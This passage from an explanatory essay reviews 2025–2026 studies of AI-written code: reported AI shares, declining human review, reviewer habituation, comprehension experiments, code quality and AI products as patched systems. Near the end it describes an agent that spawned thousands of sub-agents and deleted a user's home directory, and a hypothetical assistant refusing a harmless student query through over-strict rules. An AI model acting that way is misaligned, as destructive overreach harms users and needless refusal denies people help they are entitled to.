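The highest figures come from AI companies. Anthropic reported that its tool Claude Code had written more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase as of May 2026 (cited by Lyu and colleagues). Bodkin and colleagues cite 2026 statements by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google and Microsoft gave figures of over 20% in 2025.

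The companies calculated these shares themselves, and they sell these tools. They don't all count the same thing, since "merged" code has entered the shared codebase and "new" code may not have. None of the figures measures how much of the code a person has read.

The share of code written by AI also doesn't show whether people write less than before. Suppose a team used to write 1,000 lines a day and AI now writes 80% of its code. If the total is still 1,000 lines, the team has 800 lines of AI code to read each day. If the programmers still write 1,000 lines themselves, those lines are 20% of a total of 5,000, and the team has 4,000 lines of AI code to read. One organization in Lyu and colleagues' interviews expected its AI-generated code to grow from about 4 million lines a year to 15 million a month, or 45 times as much.

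Anthropic also reports that, as of August 2026, Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development. This means that Claude completes most of a task from a general request, while a person supervises, corrects and approves the work. Bodkin and colleagues point out that the definition doesn't require the person to understand the result.

The visible share is much lower in public projects. Programmers there usually submit changes as pull requests, which others can review before they are merged. Across 2,135 repositories (separately stored codebases) from organizations that develop AI, Bodkin and colleagues found traces of AI in about 17% of pull requests from April to June 2026, up from 3% in the last quarter of 2025. These figures are minimums because many tools leave no trace.

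### How much reviewers comment

Bodkin and colleagues also counted the comments that human reviewers left on specific lines. In early 2024, before coding agents were common, reviewers made 3.96 comments per thousand lines. By June 2026, the rate had fallen to 36% of the early 2024 level for pull requests with traces of AI and to 46% for the others. Some of those others probably contained AI-written code too.

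Much of the drop comes from the size of the changes, as the study's monthly totals show:

| | Early 2024 | June 2026, no AI detected | June 2026, AI detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comments per 1,000 lines | 3.96 | 1.82 | 1.44 |
| Lines per reviewed pull request | 366 | 603 | 772 |
| Comments per reviewed pull request | 1.45 | 1.10 | 1.11 |

Reviewers made about a quarter fewer comments on each pull request, even though the pull requests had become much longer. A careful reading at 200 lines an hour takes just under two hours for 366 lines and almost four for 772. Reviewers would have had to spend far more time on each change to examine it as closely as before.

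The share of pull requests that received any human review hardly changed. It was about 78% in early 2024, and in June 2026 it was 79% for pull requests without detected AI and 71% for those with it. The exception was a group of 42 accounts that had each merged at least 300 pull requests in a single quarter. People reviewed about half of these accounts' changes in early 2024 and 20% in June 2026. In projects that were active throughout, the June figure was 44%, so much of the fall came from projects that became active later.

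Fewer comments don't prove that people understand less. A reviewer may read a change carefully and have nothing to add, or discuss it with the author in person. An automatic reviewer may already have made the routine remarks. The programmer may have questioned the agent at length before submitting its work. The line counts also include generated files, which few people would read line by line. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) found that reviewers focus on different things, such as naming, tests or documentation, so no single feature of their comments can track all of them. Bodkin and colleagues therefore treat a falling comment rate as a reason to investigate, and warn that a stable rate doesn't prove good understanding either.

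### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests per person within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracks 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. It compares each developer's output before and after they started using AI, and adjusts for general trends using colleagues whose AI use hadn't changed in the same months.

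Developers' output rose by about 12% when they started using AI and kept rising with further use. By April 2026, the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-written, which was close to its target. Each reviewer was handling about twice as many pull requests as before. Automatic reviewers soon covered more pull requests than people did, and human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment.

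Even so, developers reversed or repaired changes after merging at about the same rate as before. This is some of the best evidence for AI maintenance, because it comes from years of real work. But if the rate stays constant while output doubles, the number of failures doubles too. Developers also reverse or repair a change only after someone notices a fault, so the patch that gave students free travel would have counted as a success for months.

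The gains were concentrated in newer code. Output barely rose in the company's older repositories, where the oldest software dates from 2012. That would make sense if changing old code depends on knowledge that neither the agent nor the code contains, as Naur's account suggests. But managers may also have assigned different kinds of work to the old repositories. Either way, a company with mostly old software shouldn't expect the same result. In the view of He and colleagues, this company, which placed no limit on AI use, is closer to the best case than to the average.

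### Whether reviewers get used to approving

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined whether people check agents' code less carefully as they get used to it. The study covered 11,429 reviews from seven months of 2025 by 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from agents. Reviewers approved 27.9% of the changes in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth, while their comments fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review.

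In the same projects, the approval rate for human-written changes fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, so the reviewers hadn't simply become more lenient. The agents' changes hadn't become smaller either. The median wait for a review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, which Yu and colleagues attribute mainly to longer queues.

Yu and colleagues consider habituation the most likely explanation, partly because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most. But better code would produce the same pattern, since reviewers approve more and comment less when they find fewer faults. The agents received updates during 2025, and the study did not measure their code's quality. They also found that a reviewer's experience predicted approval better than the date did, but experience grows over time, so the two are hard to separate. Researchers could test for habituation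 by inserting known faults into agents' changes and checking whether experienced reviewers catch fewer of them.

By contrast, *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that the share of agents' merged pull requests with no human review fell from more than half in mid-2025 to about 14% by early 2026, roughly the same as for human-written pull requests. Both studies could be right, because people may review more of the changes while examining each one less closely.

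The comparison also depends on who counts as a reviewer. For 40.1% of agents' pull requests, the only person who examined the code was the developer who had started the agent. Agents' changes get more independent review than human-written ones if she counts as an independent reviewer, but less if she counts as the author. This distinction matters less for understanding than for catching faults, because at least one person understands the code if she read it properly, but a second person may notice faults she missed.

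### Experiments on understanding

Researchers have to question people to find out what they understood, because review records show only what they did. Qiao, Shihab and colleagues (2025) asked 15 graduate students to add two features to an unfamiliar web application of 3,818 lines. The students had 30 minutes for each feature, working without the AI assistant GitHub Copilot on the first and with it on the second. After each feature, they answered eight questions about the code, such as how the application would behave without a certain block.

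With Copilot, the students finished the first part of the task in about half the time (632 seconds instead of 1,282) and passed an average of 7.2 tests out of 13 instead of 4.2. They scored 48% on the comprehension questions with Copilot and 52% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. One student passed all 13 tests by pasting in Copilot's first answer but scored 5 points on comprehension, below the group's average of 7.27.

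With 15 participants, the study couldn't rule out a moderate effect in either direction. Everyone also used Copilot second. Knowing the application better by then should have raised their scores, although they may also have been tired. The students got more done with Copilot in half an hour and learned about as much. But if a team doubles its output and learns no more per hour, it learns half as much per line of code.

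How the students used Copilot may matter more than whether they used it. Higher-scoring students went back to look at code after writing it 10.8 times on average, compared with 2.3 times for the rest. Qiao and colleagues didn't control how often students did this, so stronger students may just check their work more.

A trial by Shen and Tamkin (2026) gives better evidence of cause and effect because they randomly chose which of 52 software developers could use AI while learning a new programming library, a collection of ready-made code. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) reports that the AI users scored 17% lower on a later test without AI and didn't finish the task significantly faster. A difference in scores this large would arise by chance about 1% of the time if AI had no effect. The developers who had delegated the work to AI scored lowest.

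Both experiments used short tasks on unfamiliar material. They don't show what happens to a programmer who has maintained a system for ten years and now has an agent write her patches. She might keep most of her knowledge, or lose it slowly as the system changes.

Asking her wouldn't settle the question, because developers can badly misjudge how AI affects their work. *The Substrate Collapse* (Wheeler, 2026) describes a 2025 trial by the research organization METR, in which experienced developers took about 19% longer with AI on projects they knew well, yet believed they had been about 20% faster. METR thinks newer tools probably do save time, but the trial still shows how unreliable developers' impressions of their own speed can be.

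### What happens to the code

According to Lehman's law, a program becomes more tangled unless people work to prevent it, and that work has always been expensive. If AI agents can do it cheaply, they might slow or even reverse the tangling, even if people understand less of the code.

Liu and colleagues looked for signs of this in 302,579 AI-written changes to 6,299 public projects. They ran automatic checkers on the code before and after each change, then checked whether the problems were still in the latest version. About 9% of the changes introduced at least one problem. Most of these problems were code smells, such as an unused variable or an instruction to ignore every error. Code smells make a program harder to maintain but don't necessarily break it.

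The AI tools removed slightly more code smells than they added (439,817 against 432,748). But they added more logic errors than they removed, and about 1.5 times as many security problems as they removed. For example, Copilot replaced a number in one program with a name it never defined. The program failed when it reached that line, and a maintainer took more than three weeks to correct the error.

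The latest version of the code still contained 22.7% of the problems that AI had introduced. The share was almost the same for problems more than nine months old (22.8%) as for those less than three months old (21.3%). This suggests that developers remove most problems early and that the rest tend to stay, although the older problems came from earlier tools and partly from different projects.

The study has no comparison group of human-written changes, so it can't show whether people would have done better. Two of the researchers checked a sample of the reported problems by hand and found that about 14% were false alarms. The checking tools also detect only certain patterns.

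Some evidence on maintainability is more favourable. He et al. cite a controlled experiment in which developers extended code that others had written with AI, and it found no sign that this code was harder to maintain.

Keeping a program in order over many patches is harder. *SlopCodeBench* (2026) tests this by having agents repeatedly extend their own programs as new requirements arrive, leaving the design decisions to them. No agent fully completed any of the 36 problems, and the best passed 14.8% of the 196 stages. The code became more repetitive, with its complexity concentrated in fewer places, and it deteriorated faster than a sample of maintained Python projects. Prompts that asked for better code improved the early versions but didn't stop the decline. These tests date from March 2026, so newer models may do better.

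Developers who build coding agents told Lyu and colleagues about similar habits. One said that agents write extremely long functions and add "if" statements instead of changing the existing structure. The railway's third programmer did something similar when she limited free travel to ages 1 to 4. Another developer found the same thousand lines in two places, next to a function that nothing used.

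Agents did much better in the Bun port, where the design stayed the same and about a million existing checks could catch mistakes. More radically, one of Lyu and colleagues' interviewees suggested keeping the specifications, tests and tools but letting AI rewrite the program from scratch when necessary. In their survey, 67.1% of respondents considered this effective. It would stop patches from piling up, and it resembles Naur's advice to discard a program whose programmers have left. But anything missing from the specification and tests could change with each new version. For example, the railway might lose the college's bill without noticing if nobody had written a test for it.

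### Who understands a file that an agent wrote

When a team wants to know who understands a file, it usually looks up who wrote it. Project histories record authorship automatically, and researchers have built measures from these records. The best known is the truck factor, the smallest number of developers whose departure would leave a project unable to continue. Wheeler cites a study of 133 popular projects in which about two thirds had a truck factor of one or two.

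Suppose the railway's software has 100 files, of which Ann wrote 40, Ben 35 and Carla 25. The railway assumes that the project is stuck once more than half of the files have lost their author. If Ann leaves, 40 files have lost their author. If Ben leaves too, 75 have, so the truck factor is 2.

Now suppose an agent writes all 100 files, and Ann, Ben and Carla approve them in the same proportions. If the history lists whoever approved a file as its author, the truck factor is still 2. But the three may not have read any of the code, and in that case the project is already stuck even though all of them are still there.

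Wheeler argues that AI has made all such measures invalid. Writing a substantial piece of code usually forced its author to work out what it should do, although people could forget their own code or paste in code they didn't understand. Approving an agent's code doesn't require that work, so someone with the same record can now understand the file fully or not at all. Wheeler adds that adjustments such as giving more weight to changes that people reviewed at length can't repair the measures, because the record doesn't show what the reviewers understood.

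That last claim is too strong, given that Wheeler offers no new data. Someone who made 20 detailed comments on a change has probably understood more of it than someone who approved it within a minute, so review records should still be of some use. Authorship also remains useful for files that people wrote themselves. Researchers could test Wheeler's prediction that some systems will have a good truck factor but score badly when people have to answer questions about the code, and that their teams will struggle to resolve serious failures.

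The loss of this signal may already affect who gets careful review. *On Autopilot?* (2026), a study of open-source projects, found that 79% of the merged pull requests people had produced with AI received no review or comment from anyone else. Developers who had written little of a project's existing code got such changes approved faster, and with less scrutiny, than its core members did. Their changes may have been simpler, but these developers are also the least likely to know what else depends on the code.

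A team can replace the lost signal by asking people to show what they know, as comprehension audits do. Wheeler suggests, for example, asking them to predict what the system will do with an unfamiliar input. Such checks take people's time, whereas calculating a truck factor takes almost none.

### AI products as patched systems

A product built on AI is also a patched system. Suppose the railway adds an assistant that answers passengers' questions about fares. It consists of a language model from a supplier, written instructions, filters that block unsuitable answers, tools that look up timetables and prices, and ordinary code that connects them. Different people change these parts at different times, and any change can alter what the assistant tells a passenger.

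D. Sculley and colleagues at Google summed up the underlying problem in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015) with the principle that changing anything changes everything. A model that learns from several inputs mixes them together, so engineers can't change one without changing how the model uses the others.

For example, suppose a model predicts train delays from rainfall at two nearby weather stations, a and b, whose readings are almost always equal. Training might produce

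delay in minutes = 0.5a + 0.5b,

with rainfall in millimetres. After 10 mm of rain, the model predicts a delay of 10 minutes. If station b fails and reports zero, the prediction drops to 5 minutes. If the engineers remove b and train the model again, the weight on a rises to about 1, although nothing about station a has changed. Any other program that relied on the old weight of 0.5 is now wrong.

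Products built on language models can also change when the supplier updates the model, which Lyu and colleagues call "change nothing, change everything". Their interviewees described rules and workarounds that had helped a weaker model but made a stronger one perform worse. The railway might tell its assistant never to discuss student fares without a college card number, because an early model had offered the discount to everyone. A later model might apply the rule so strictly that it refuses to tell a student where to get a card. By then, the person who wrote the rule may have left, and nobody can be sure it is safe to delete.

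Finding the cause of a bad answer is also harder than in ordinary software. Lyu and colleagues explain that the fault can come from the model, the surrounding code, a tool or a combination of them, so there may be no single faulty line to repair. The railway can restore its own earlier instructions, but it can return to the earlier model only if the supplier still offers it.

Regression tests also help less, because a model can answer the same question differently each time. If the assistant answers 95% of questions correctly, its score on 100 test questions varies by about 2 in either direction between runs, so a real fall to 93% is easy to miss. The railway would need about 2,200 questions for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting that fall at the usual 5% significance level. One of Lyu and colleagues' interviewees said that running such tests after every change would be too expensive.

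Written instructions are also an unreliable safeguard. One interviewee described an agent that started several thousand others, which lost track of their instructions and deleted a user's home directory. In the survey, 80.8% of respondents considered it effective to enforce the most important limits outside the model's instructions, for example by withholding permission to delete files. The railway could let the assistant explain fares but have the ticket software calculate every price. If the model changed, the assistant might then mislead a passenger about the student discount, but it couldn't alter what the machine charges.
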